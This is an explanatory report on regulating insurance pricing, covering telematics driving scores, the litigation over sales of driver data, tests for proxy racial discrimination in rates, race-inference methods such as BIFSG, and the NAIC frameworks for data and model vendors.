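| Predicted collisions per million miles | 0.538 | 0.575 |
| Safety Score | 87.9 | 85.8 |

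The night driver brakes hard half as often but gets the lower score. She would score 94.3 if she drove the same way by day, so driving at night lowers her score by 8.5 points.

Tesla assumes a score of 90 for new customers and then adjusts the premium monthly. Suppose each point below 90 adds 1 percent to a premium of $150 a month, and each point above 90 takes 1 percent off. The day driver would pay about $153 and the night driver about $156. If the night driver drove during the day instead, the premium would be about $144.

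She could also raise her score by driving less herself. Tesla gives a score of 100 to every mile driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance software. If she used it for half her miles, her combined score would be

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 85.8 = 92.9.

In some states this combined score sets the premium. A reviewer should ask what claims data support the 100, because Tesla assigns it without measuring anything about the trip and also sells the software.

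### Whether monitored drivers have fewer claims

Drivers who accept monitoring may have fewer claims because safer drivers are more willing to join, or because people drive more carefully when they know the insurer is watching. The insurer needs to know which, because the extra caution may disappear when the monitoring stops.

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, separated the two effects using a large US insurer's records on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug in a device for up to six months in exchange for an immediate discount, averaging 4.6 percent, and a later adjustment based on their driving. The economists used only policies with one driver and one car, which largely avoided uncertainty about who was driving.

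They first compared the claims of monitored drivers during and after monitoring. To remove changes unrelated to the device, they subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same periods. Monitored drivers had 0.009 fewer liability claims per six months while the device was in the car, a reduction of 23 percent. The device stayed in the car for an average of 142 days, so a full six months of monitoring would have reduced claims by about 30 percent.

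The economists then compared monitored and unmonitored drivers during the first six months, holding the insurer's usual rating factors fixed. The monitored group had 0.014 fewer claims per driver. Safer driving during monitoring accounted for 0.009 of the difference, or 64 percent. The remaining 0.005 came from safer drivers choosing to be monitored.

This division assumes that drivers' improvement did not outlast the monitoring. The insurer had no claims records from before these customers arrived, so the study measured improvement by how much worse people drove after monitoring ended. If monitoring taught some drivers lasting habits, the calculation would count them as people who had been safer all along.

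The scores also predicted later claims. In the six months after monitoring, drivers who had completed the program had 22 percent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers. The best-scoring fifth had 60 percent fewer, and the worst-scoring fifth had 40 percent more. Even after the economists controlled for other rating factors, drivers who scored one standard deviation worse than average had 29 percent more claims at the first renewal. An insurer therefore has good reason to use such a score after the device is gone, even though many drivers will be less careful once monitoring ends.

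A compulsory program might not work as well, because drivers who volunteer may be better able to change how they drive. Also, 27 percent of the drivers who started monitoring did not finish. Nearly all of them left in the first two months, when they could see their projected adjustment and quit without penalty. They were counted as unmonitored in the study.

### Whether monitoring changes driving

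Claims are too rare to show how an individual driver changes from week to week, so Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017) used sensor data in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*. They studied 135,540 people in 15 states who requested quotes from one insurer between March 2012 and November 2014. About 30 percent accepted a monitoring device for up to 26 weeks. It beeped when they braked hard, and an app showed them their daily results. The insurer promised never to charge participants more, and their permanent discounts averaged 12 percent.

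The researchers compared each driver with their own record in earlier weeks. After six months, hard braking had fallen by an average of 21 percent, but mileage had not. Drivers improved more in states with no-fault insurance, where premiums tend to be higher, so a percentage discount is worth more. This suggests that drivers responded to money as well as to the beeps. The published version, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2019), also linked negative feedback to greater improvement.

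Simple averages overstate the improvement because participants who braked hard were more likely to drop out. Daily hard brakes fell from an average of 5.5 in the first week to fewer than 3 in the last, but about 35 percent of participants left early, many of them just after the insurer updated their discounts. Following the same people over time removes most of this distortion.

The 21 percent figure could be too low, because people may already have been driving carefully in the first week. It could also overstate the gain in safety, since a driver can learn to avoid the beep without becoming less likely to crash. Jin and Vasserman's claims data are better evidence on safety. Together the studies are strong evidence that monitoring improves the driving of people who volunteer, at least while they are being monitored.

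### Errors, shared cars and night shifts

Tesla excludes hard braking at a yellow light from a driver's score only if the car detects the light. Older cars can't do this, and newer ones can miss the light in bad weather or when a camera is blocked, so the same stop can lower one owner's score and not another's. Some older cars also can't measure following distance. Tesla assigns them all a value of 22 percent, whether the driver tailgates or keeps a safe distance, and adjusts the formula so that a score of 100 is still possible.

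A reviewer can ask the insurer to compare recorded events with video or more accurate instruments, across different cars, phones and weather. The insurer should also explain how a customer can get a false event removed.

Shared cars create a different problem. Tesla's score belongs to the car, whoever drives it. Suppose a parent drives 700 miles a month with a score of 95, and a teenager drives 300 miles in the same car, on different days, with a score of 75. The car's score is

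0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 75 = 89.

That may be a sensible way to price the car's insurance, but treating 89 as the parent's score would be a mistake. Tesla doesn't transfer the score to another car the owner buys. A phone app follows its owner rather than the car, so it may record a trip the owner takes as a passenger in someone else's car.

Night workers are a harder case, because the score can be accurate about when they drive and still seem unfair. Tesla weights late-night hours by risk. In version 2.2 of its score, time between 3 and 4 AM counted in full, while time between 11 PM and midnight counted at only 21 percent. A driver could reach a late-night value of 10 percent by spending 10 percent of driving time between 3 and 4 AM, or 47 percent between 11 PM and midnight.

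Someone who finished work at 3 AM and drove only to and from the job could spend half of all driving time in the most heavily penalized hour. Version 2.2 capped the late-night value at 14.2 percent, but a value at the cap still raised predicted collisions by 57 percent. An earlier version counted driving as late-night from 10 PM. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla updates Safety Score to Version 2.1, adjusts Late-Night Driving metric* reports that Tesla moved the start to 11 PM after customers complained that 10 PM was too early and raised their premiums.

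Driving late at night is more dangerous partly because some drivers are drunk or exhausted. A sober nurse on her usual route still pays a rate based on the average risk at that hour. The reviewer could ask whether regular night commuters have the same losses as other night drivers. If they do, the penalty reflects their losses, and the state still has to decide whether night workers should pay it, much as California is deciding about unmarried drivers.

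### When the software changes

The two drivers in the example would have scored differently under version 2.2.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Day driver | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Night driver | 82.5 | 85.8 |

These figures use a late-night value of 10 percent throughout, although Tesla also revised the hourly weights. The night driver gains 3.3 points without changing how she drives. Her premium may not fall, because the insurer can change the relativity for each score at the same time. A reviewer should therefore ask the insurer to run both versions on the same trips and show whose premiums would change.

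A summary of the changes may not be enough. Version 2.2 of Tesla's score dropped the forward-collision warnings that version 2.1 counted, but the only key change Tesla listed was a new way of measuring speeding. Customers also switch versions at different times. Those in Colorado moved to version 2.2 at renewals starting May 31, 2025, and those in Arizona at renewals starting June 15.

Scores can change even if the formula stays the same. If Tesla updated its cars to recognize more yellow lights, the cars would record fewer hard brakes and scores would rise. A regulator who had approved only the formula might never hear about the update. One remedy is to require notice of any change to how the software detects events, along with a test of how the change affects scores.

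### Discounts as the price of privacy

An insurer can call monitoring voluntary and still make refusal expensive, because it may raise the base rate to pay for the discounts. Suppose each customer pays $900, and half then accept monitoring for an average discount of 12 percent. To collect the same total, the insurer would charge monitored customers about $843 and the others about $957.

This difference would be fair by the usual insurance standard if monitored drivers cost 12 percent less to insure. A discount for joining is harder to justify. The insurer has not yet seen how the customer drives, so the discount is partly a payment for data. It could still reflect costs, because safer drivers are more likely to join. The reviewer should ask for separate evidence for the joining discount and the later adjustment.

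Refusing monitoring can also become a sign of high risk. Suppose three drivers cost $650, $800 and $950 to insure, and without monitoring each pays the average of $800. The safest driver can save $150 by joining the program. The average cost of the other two is then $875, so the middle driver can save $75 by joining too. If she does, the last driver pays $950 whether he joins or not, because refusing now reveals his risk as well.

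People's dislike of monitoring can stop this process. Jin and Vasserman estimated that the average customer would give up $93 to avoid being monitored, which includes both the effort of driving carefully and the loss of privacy. At that figure, the middle driver in the example would refuse monitoring, since it would save only $75. Competition also helped stop the process, because an insurer that surcharged unmonitored customers would have lost them to other companies. But these results come from a period when few drivers had monitored policies. If most people joined, the pressure on the rest could be greater.

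Joining also does not guarantee a lower price. Maryland's regulator found that in 2023 telematics lowered rates for 31.2 percent of enrolled drivers, raised them for 23.6 percent and left them unchanged for 45.2 percent (Darmiento, 2026, *Bill that would have allowed insurers to track driving habits dies*). A customer should know before joining whether the score can raise the premium. Participants in the program Jin and Vasserman studied learned which behaviors counted and the range of possible price adjustments, but not how the insurer calculated the adjustment from those behaviors.

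The insurer may also keep part of the gain. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the study, explains that competitors cannot see a driver's score, so the insurer can charge a safe driver less than competitors would but more than her expected cost justifies. In the economists' model, a rule making the data available to competitors would lower monitored drivers' premiums, but insurers would then offer less monitoring, and customers as a whole would be worse off. This prediction covers one market, and no state has tested it.

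### State rules and California's bill

California is the only state that does not allow insurers to use driving data to set auto rates, according to Capitol Weekly's *Driving data bill stalls…again* (2026). The main rating factor under the state's Proposition 103 is a driver's safety record, which insurers judge by the points the motor vehicle department assigns for violations and at-fault accidents. Tesla's customers in California can see a Safety Score, but it does not affect their premiums.

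Rules differ in other states. Tesla tells customers that their premiums can change monthly, but that some states cap the effect of a change in score and that using its self-driving software counts in only some states. Maryland allows insurers to raise premiums based on the score. The state also studied what insurers collect and found that it included trip routes, days driven and how closely drivers followed other cars. CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data* reported that most insurers there used outside companies to gather the data.

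In 2026, Assemblymember Tina McKinnor tried to change California's rule with Assembly Bill 311, which would have let insurers use telematics to establish the driving record of customers who opted in. According to CalMatters' *AB 311* (2026), insurers would have needed written consent, could not have penalized people who refused, and could have collected data on driving but not biometrics, audio, video or unrelated location data. The bill would also have let insurers use the data only for auto rates and required them to describe their programs in rate applications, according to Insurance Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers to Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026).

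The bill's sponsor, the road safety group Streets Are For Everyone, argued that the bill would pay people to put down their phones and leave more space between cars. The monitoring studies support part of that argument, though neither measured phone use. The Consumer Federation of America's *Oppose AB 311* (2026), a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, accepted that telematics showed some promise for safety but opposed the bill because it lacked tests for unfair discrimination and requirements to disclose how the algorithms work.

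The state's insurance department objected that insurers might escape responsibility when data companies outside its authority violated privacy. Consumer Watchdog feared that brokers could identify drivers from supposedly anonymous data. It also argued that Proposition 103 makes everything in a rate public, while telematics scores are private by nature. Tesla's published formula is a counterexample, although outsiders still can't check whether its cars record events correctly.

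The department estimated that oversight would also require 14 more staff, at a cost of $2.03 million in the first year, $3.90 million in the second and $3.62 million a year after that. The bill provided no way to pay for them. On August 13, the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill, and it died when the session ended. Senator Roger Niello, vice chair of the insurance committee, thought the cost was the likely reason. A lobbyist for insurers said the insurers and the department had been close to agreeing on amendments.

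The two sides disagreed about whether legislators could pass such a bill. Consumer Watchdog said that hiding what goes into a rate would require a new public vote. Damian Kevitt, founder of the sponsoring group, replied that Proposition 103 never defined a motor vehicle record, so two-thirds of the legislature could add telematics to it.

### General Motors and the data brokers

An insurer can also buy driving data about people who never joined its monitoring program. A filing might describe the resulting score accurately without revealing that the drivers did not know anyone was selling their data.

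General Motors collected driving data through OnStar, its connected-car service, and a feature called Smart Driver. California prosecutors allege that GM began selling the data in 2020 to LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics, which supply information to insurers. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office says GM earned about $20 million from the sales nationwide. A New York Times report exposed the practice in 2024, according to Engadget's *GM agrees to pay $12.75 million to settle California lawsuit*.

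In a January 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that GM had used a misleading enrollment process and had sold precise location and driving data without drivers' consent. A final order that the FTC approved in January 2026 bars GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must get express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from connected cars, with exceptions such as emergencies. It must also let drivers get a copy of their data and ask for its deletion.

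In May 2026 GM agreed to pay $12.75 million to settle the California case, subject to court approval. The settlement also bans it from selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. California insurers could not have used the data to set auto rates, but that rule did not stop GM from collecting and selling it.

On April 22, 2026, federal judge Thomas Thrash in Georgia let drivers proceed with most of their claims in a proposed class action against GM, LexisNexis and Verisk, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026). The claims against GM include alleged violations of federal wiretapping law. LexisNexis and Verisk face claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports and similar records about consumers. The judge found that the drivers had described valid claims but did not decide whether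 they had proved them.

### Texas against Allstate and Arity

Drivers in the GM case knew they had a connected car, but Texas accuses Allstate and its data subsidiary, Arity, of collecting driving data through software hidden in other companies' phone apps. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued in January 2025, alleging that they had gathered trillions of miles of location data from more than 45 million people. According to *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (Claims Journal, 2025), the state also alleges that Allstate used the data in its own underwriting and sold it to other insurers, and that insurers used it to raise premiums and deny coverage.

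It is easier to tell from phone data that the phone's owner is in a moving car than to tell who is driving. If the allegations are true, a person could have paid more for insurance because an app unrelated to insurance recorded a trip they took as a passenger, and they would have had little reason to look for an error.

The courts have not reached those questions. On April 10, 2025, a Texas trial judge ruled that the state could not sue either company there. Allstate is neither headquartered nor incorporated in Texas, and the judge found that Arity also lacked a sufficient presence in the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025).

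Texas appealed the ruling on Arity. At the hearing on May 21, 2026, Arity's lawyer argued that Paxton should have sued in Illinois, where the company is based. Chief Justice Scott Brister was skeptical, but the justices seemed divided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). No decision had appeared by early December.

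## Testing results across groups

A rating plan's list of factors shows whether the plan uses race directly, but permitted factors can still stand in for race. Regulators can look for this by comparing results across racial groups, though they must first decide which comparison matters, and insurers rarely know their customers' race.

### What a blind model learns

Suppose an insurer sorts drivers into a low-risk and a high-risk class. Half of all drivers belong to group A and half to group B, and the law forbids the insurer to use group in its prices. The expected losses per year are:

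| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk class | $400 | $600 |
| High-risk class | $800 | $1,000 |

In either group, a high-risk driver costs $400 more than a low-risk driver. But group B makes up 80 percent of the high-risk class and 20 percent of the low-risk class. An insurer that knows only a driver's class will charge the average cost of that class:

low risk: 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 600 = 440 dollars

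high risk: 0.2 × 800 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 960 dollars.

The prices differ by $520, but the difference in risk class adds only $400 to any driver's cost. The other $120 is proxy discrimination. The high-risk class predicts losses partly because most of its drivers belong to group B.

In 2022 the actuarial researcher Mathias Lindholm and three coauthors proposed a way to remove this effect. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, give the formula, which in this example is

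price for a class = sum over groups of (expected loss for that class and group × group's share of all drivers)

The blind model weights each group by its share of the class. Lindholm's method uses the same population shares for every class, so a driver's class no longer affects the price by revealing the driver's likely group:

low risk: 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 600 = 500 dollars

high risk: 0.5 × 800 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 900 dollars.

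The difference is now $400. Population shares are the most natural weights, according to *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), but an insurer might choose others, for instance to make total premiums match total losses. In this example, the totals already match. The insurer, or someone working for it, still needs to know drivers' race to estimate the four expected losses, even though the aim is to remove race from prices.

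### Three standards that disagree

Proxy discrimination depends on why a factor predicts losses, while disparate impact depends only on the result. A third standard, conditional demographic parity, requires the groups to pay the same on average after the reviewer controls for a list of permitted factors. The table applies four pricing rules to the same drivers. The last column shows the average absolute difference between each driver's price and expected loss.

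| Pricing rule | Low-risk price | High-risk price | Average for A | Average for B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group | $400 or $600 | $800 or $1,000 | $480 | $920 | $0 |
| Blind to group | $440 | $960 | $544 | $856 | $64 |
| Lindholm's method | $500 | $900 | $580 | $820 | $100 |
| One price for all | $700 | $700 | $700 | $700 | $260 |

If risk class is a permitted factor, the blind model satisfies conditional demographic parity, because A and B drivers in the same class pay the same price. It still involves proxy discrimination, and group B pays 57 percent more on average. Lindholm's method removes the proxy discrimination, but group B still pays 41 percent more. Only the single price eliminates the gap, and under it low-risk drivers in group A pay $300 more than they cost to insure.

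The result of a conditional demographic parity test can depend on which rating factors are permitted. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, point out that if regulators permit every factor in the model, the test amounts to leaving the protected trait out of the model, and if they permit none, it requires equal average prices across groups. An insurer and a regulator using different lists of permitted factors could therefore test the same prices and reach opposite conclusions.

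### The actuarial objection

Actuaries can object that any move down the table makes prices less accurate. Under Lindholm's method, the insurer would charge each high-risk driver $60 less than it expects to pay out for them and recover the money from low-risk drivers. A competitor still using the blind model could win those low-risk drivers by charging them $440.

Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) proved in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* that this conflict is unavoidable beyond a certain point. To make the mix of groups more similar across price classes, an insurer must eventually put drivers with different costs in the same class. They calculated the minimum accuracy it loses by doing so. They also found that two plans with equally mixed classes can lose very different amounts of accuracy in reaching the same target for what each group pays, so a regulator can't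 judge that loss from the mix of groups alone.

The reply is that the blind price isn't the most accurate one either. An insurer could match every expected loss in the table by using group membership, but the law already forbids that. If an insurer may not charge a driver $200 more for belonging to group B, it is hard to see why it should be allowed to charge high-risk drivers $120 more because most of them belong to group B. A rule that applied to every insurer would also keep competitors from undercutting those that comply.

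This reply is more convincing if the insurer has no better way to explain the $200 difference. If B drivers cost more because they drive farther, the insurer could measure mileage. Drivers with the same class and mileage would then cost the same whatever their group, and the blind price would equal Lindholm's. The correction may also be smaller in practice than in this example, where the proxy effect is 23 percent of the difference between the classes. In the FTC's study of credit scores, the proxy effect was about a ninth of the increase in African Americans' predicted costs.

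Some regulators already want more than accurate prices. Cavanaugh, Merkord and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Perspectives on Algorithmic Bias and Unfair Discrimination*, surveyed insurance regulators in all 50 states and received ten responses. Most of the ten said actuarial soundness alone did not satisfy their concerns about unfair discrimination. Regulators already working on the issue may have been more likely to respond.

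### Colorado's statute

The Colorado General Assembly took a position between the two sides in *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021). The bill restricts insurers' use of external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and occupation, and of models that include such data. It covers race, color, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression, and it applies to marketing and claims handling as well as prices.

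The statute defines unfair discrimination in three parts. The data or model must correlate with a protected trait, its use must lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group with that trait, and that outcome must exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. A group can therefore lawfully pay more if its losses justify the difference.

In the example, this definition could support either side. The high-risk class costs $960 per driver, so an insurer could say its price matches its losses. A regulator could answer that only $400 of the $520 difference comes from risk class. The statute doesn't specify what counts as a "reasonable correlation".

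The law leaves the method of testing to the insurance commissioner, who must first consult insurers, consumer representatives and others about each type of insurance. Insurers do not have to ask customers their race, and they get a reasonable time to fix a model that fails. Most of what they submit stays confidential, and people suing an insurer can't use it as evidence. The commissioner may publish combined or anonymous data, but outsiders would have trouble checking a particular insurer's test.

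### Colorado's draft tests

In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance drafted a testing rule for life insurers, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. Each year, an insurer using external data would estimate every applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address, then compare Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with white applicants.

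| Test | Method | Result that requires action |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome | A statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points |
| Prices | Linear regression on the premium per $1,000 of coverage | A statistically significant gap of at least 5 percent of the average rate |
| Variables | Two regressions using all the insurer's variables, one of which adds race | Any difference in the coefficient of an external variable |

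In the first two tests, the insurer could control only for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use. If it approved 90 percent of white applicants and 84 percent of comparable Black applicants, and the difference was significant, the third test would follow. A gap caused entirely by medical history might also lead to the third test, because the first two don't control for it. The third test includes medical history and is supposed to identify the external variables responsible for the gap.

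The driving example shows a serious flaw in that test. Under the blind model, every driver pays $440, and high-risk drivers pay an additional $520. A regression of those prices on risk class gives a coefficient of $520. Adding group to the regression doesn't change that coefficient, because class already explains every price, so the test finds no proxy discrimination. If the regulator used claims instead of prices, adding group would lower the coefficient from $520 to $400, and the test would reveal the problem. The FTC used claims when it looked for a proxy effect in credit scores.

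Actual decisions and prices rarely fit a simple regression this well. When the fit is imperfect, adding race will usually move most coefficients at least slightly, and under the draft any movement makes an external variable unfairly discriminatory. The result could depend more on how well the regression reproduces the insurer's formula than on whether a variable is a proxy for race. The third test also leaves out whether losses justify the difference, which is part of the statute's definition.

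The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported Colorado's aim but suggested changes to the test design. Life insurers proposed an alternative in June 2024. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026), the proposal would have given insurers more freedom in choosing controls and tested for racial gaps only after accounting for the model's own output. This would miss much of the problem, because drivers in A and B who get the same rating from the blind model pay the same price. A comparison that controls for the rating will therefore find no gap, however much the rating relies on group. It could still detect discrimination by employees who overrode the model.

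Colorado has not finished the rule. In spring 2025 it planned to request data from auto insurers so it could write a testing rule for them too, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Academy Comments to CO DOI on PPA Data Call* (2025). On June 10, 2026, the division reissued a bulletin excusing life, auto and health insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports until it adopts standards, as ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains. A separate rule on how insurers manage their models is already in force, but five years after the statute passed, insurers still had no official method for testing whether their models complied.

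### New York's circular letter

In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which covers the use of external consumer data and AI in underwriting and pricing for all kinds of insurance. Insurers choose their own statistical methods, and the department does not expect them to collect race data just for testing. Xin and colleagues note that insurers may infer race with accepted methods.

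An insurer that finds a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group should look for a legitimate explanation. Even if it finds one, it should search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet its business needs, and adopt any it finds. Colorado's draft does not include this search, so an insurer there could stop testing once its gap fell below 5 percent, even if it could easily reduce the gap further.

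In the driving example, Lindholm's method would be a candidate. It narrows the gap between the groups' average prices from $312 to $240 but raises the average pricing error from $64 to $100. The insurer must judge whether the less accurate prices still meet its needs, and it has an interest in deciding that they don't. A search can also fail for good reasons, as the FTC's search for a less discriminatory credit score did.

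The choice of measure can also change the result. New York's January 2024 proposal included the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. In employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign. If two groups have approval rates of 84 and 90 percent, the ratio is 0.93, well above 0.80, but the 6-point gap would exceed Colorado's threshold.

### A test of 34 Illinois insurers

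Two of the same researchers, Huang and Hooker (2026), applied tests like these to real prices in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. They used quotes that ProPublica had published in 2017, covering 34 auto insurers and 923 Illinois ZIP codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The average premium was $482 in the 104 ZIP codes where at least half of residents were not white, 35 percent higher than the $356 average elsewhere. Average losses in those 104 ZIP codes were 12 percent higher.

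The researchers controlled for the state's figures on local losses and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. All 34 insurers still quoted more in the mostly minority areas, by between $34 and $158 a year. Every gap exceeded a tolerance of 5 percent of the average premium, or about $18.50. Huang and Hooker also applied a looser standard based on the 0.80 ratio, which half the insurers would have met.

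The 34 company results are good evidence that drivers in mostly minority neighborhoods faced higher quotes than the state's loss figures would predict. They are weaker evidence that any one company discriminated, because the loss figures were averages across insurers from 2012 to 2014, and an insurer's own claims could have justified more of the difference. The insurance industry made a similar objection when ProPublica first published its analysis. The results are also not independent, because some of the companies belong to the same group, including four from GEICO.

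Huang and Hooker's main finding is that an ordinary regression can misstate the uncertainty in a racial price gap. The regression treats the part of a price it can't explain as random noise. But a pricing formula gives the same customer the same quote every time, so the unexplained part comes from features of the formula that the regression leaves out, and those features may be more common in minority areas. After they corrected for this, the standard error of the racial gap ranged from 31 percent smaller to 78 percent larger than under the usual calculation. An auditor using the usual method could be overconfident about one insurer and too cautious about another.

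The error was far larger in the test for proxy discrimination, which, like Colorado's, compares a coefficient before and after adding race. The usual method treats the two coefficients as if they came from separate samples. Because they come from the same prices, they tend to rise and fall together, and their difference is much less uncertain than either coefficient alone:

variance of the difference = variance of the first + variance of the second − 2 × their covariance

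Suppose each coefficient has a standard error of 0.10 and the correlation between them is 0.99. The standard error of their difference is 0.014, but an auditor who leaves out the covariance term will get 0.14. In the Illinois data, including that term reduced the standard error by 92 percent on average. The test flagged none of the 34 insurers until the term was included. The change in the coefficient was then statistically significant for all of them, and for 16 it was also larger than 10 percent, the minimum the researchers had set.

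Those 16 results do not prove that the insurers used a proxy for race. The test examined the state's measure of local losses, which need not appear in any company's rating plan. The test also used quotes rather than claims, so it has the same weakness as Colorado's third test.

Huang and Hooker also proposed reversing the burden of proof. Suppose an insurer's estimated racial gap is 8 percent, with a standard error of 5 points. The gap isn't statistically significant, so under Colorado's draft the insurer would need no further testing, even though the true gap could plausibly be 16 percent. Under Huang and Hooker's rule, an insurer passes only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval, here about 0 to 16 percent, lies within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percent, this insurer would get a third verdict, "insufficient information", and would have to collect more data. Colorado's approach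 is easiest on insurers with few customers, because even a large gap may not be significant for them, while Huang and Hooker's rule could leave those insurers without a verdict for years.

### Inferring race from a name and address

The method in Colorado's draft is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts for where the applicant lives and for their first name:

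probability of a race = (share of people with the surname who are of that race × share of that race living in the area × share of that race with the first name) ÷ (the same product added up over all races)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. The applicant's neighborhood contains 4 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. Before considering the first name, the probability that the applicant is Black is

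(0.5 × 4) ÷ (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.80.

If the first name is twice as common among white people, the probability falls to 0.67. An insurer that gives each person the most likely label would count this applicant as Black, with a one in three chance of being wrong.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, names are unrelated to each other and to where people live. Relatives with the same surname who live near each other violate that assumption. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) shows that estimates for women can also be wrong when many of them take the surname of a husband of another race. The error grows with the number of such women, how much their surnames distort the estimates of their race, and how much their outcomes differ from those of other women of their race.

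Xin and colleagues checked BIFSG against the records of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. It correctly labeled 91 percent of white voters but only 65 percent of Black voters, and it labeled nearly a third of Black voters as white. Of the people it labeled Black, 22 percent were white.

Such errors can hide a gap in prices. Suppose Black drivers pay $100 more than white drivers, and the labels are wrong as often as in North Carolina. Leaving out other races, about 77 percent of the people labeled Black really are Black, as are 11 percent of those labeled white. If the errors have no connection to price, the measured gap is

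(0.77 − 0.11) × 100 = 66 dollars.

But the errors are often related to price, because the method relies on neighborhoods. It is more likely to label a white person "Black" if they live in a mostly Black area, and a Black person "white" if they live in a mostly white area. If insurers charge more in mostly Black areas, these errors move people who pay high prices into the "Black" category and people who pay low prices out of it.

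Xin and colleagues found that inferred race can overstate disparities when they matched the voters to average auto premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. Based on self-reported race, Black drivers' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white drivers'. Random mislabeling would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but the inferred labels increased it to $3.42. The gap based on inferred race was still about 30 percent too large after the researchers controlled for age, sex and neighborhood income, poverty and unemployment. Their data probably exaggerate the role of location, since they assigned the same premium to everyone of the same age and sex in a ZIP code. Still, a regulator can't assume that inferred race always understates disparities.

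Using the probabilities instead of a single label avoids some of these errors. An applicant with a 67 percent chance of being Black would count as two-thirds of a Black applicant. *ℓBISG* (2026) reports that this cut the average error in estimates of a population's racial makeup from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0. Colorado's draft appears to require a single label, since its regressions treat each race as a yes-or-no variable. Probabilities are better for measuring group averages, but they do not fully correct errors related to price.

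### Better data on race

Regulators disagree about whether to infer race. Three of the ten who answered the survey by Cavanaugh and colleagues opposed BIFSG, one of them because of its high error rate. Another thought that insurers should ask customers to volunteer their race for use in testing. That would avoid guessing, but the customers who answered might differ from those who didn't, and some might worry that the insurer would use the information to set their price.

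Government records are another option. The FTC and Texas regulators used them, but only for their studies of credit scores. A state that wanted to test every insurer each year would need ongoing access to such records, along with rules to protect them.

An independent organization could also hold the data. In the arrangement that Zhang and colleagues studied, the insurer sends the organization information on policies and claims. The organization also has a record of each person's race, which is deliberately wrong some of the time so that no single record reveals a person's race with certainty. If the organization knows how often the records are wrong, it can correct for the errors across thousands of customers and estimate the four expected losses that Lindholm's method requires. The correction is reliable only if the errors are random, as they would be if a computer introduced them, so it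 is not reliable for BIFSG's estimates, whose errors are not random.

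## Reaching vendors and company controls

A regulator who finds an unexplained gap in an insurer's prices may need answers from an outside vendor. Insurers buy credit-based insurance scores, telematics scores and ratings of roof condition, often from firms that hold no insurance license. A state can examine an insurer, reject its rates or revoke its license, but it usually has none of these powers over the firm that designed the score.

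States have mostly worked around this by pressing the insurer, for example by refusing to approve a rate until someone explains the score behind it. But the insurer may not know the formula either, and regulators can repeat each other's work. If 40 insurers use the same score in 30 states, it could appear in 1,200 separate filings. Insurers also buy models that rate filings don't include, such as those that flag suspicious claims or choose whom to advertise to.

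### From required to voluntary registration

Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont drafted a plan to deal with vendors directly, according to NAIC minutes (2025). The NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), released for comment that December, would require a vendor to register before insurers could use its data or models. Regulators would also assess how the vendor managed its models, although the draft leaves the assessor's name blank.

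The next version, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (July 8, 2026), makes registration voluntary and covers far fewer products.

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Types of insurance | All | Property and casualty, such as auto and home |
| Uses | Pricing, underwriting, claims, medical utilization review, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
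| Registration | Required before insurers may use the product | Voluntary, in a registry run by the NAIC |
| Vendor's controls | Regulators assess and approve them | The vendor describes them |
| Filing of a model | A state may require it, depending on risk | By the insurer or the vendor, as the regulator requests |
| If the vendor withholds information | The state may bar insurers from using the model | The state may bar insurers from using the model or data |

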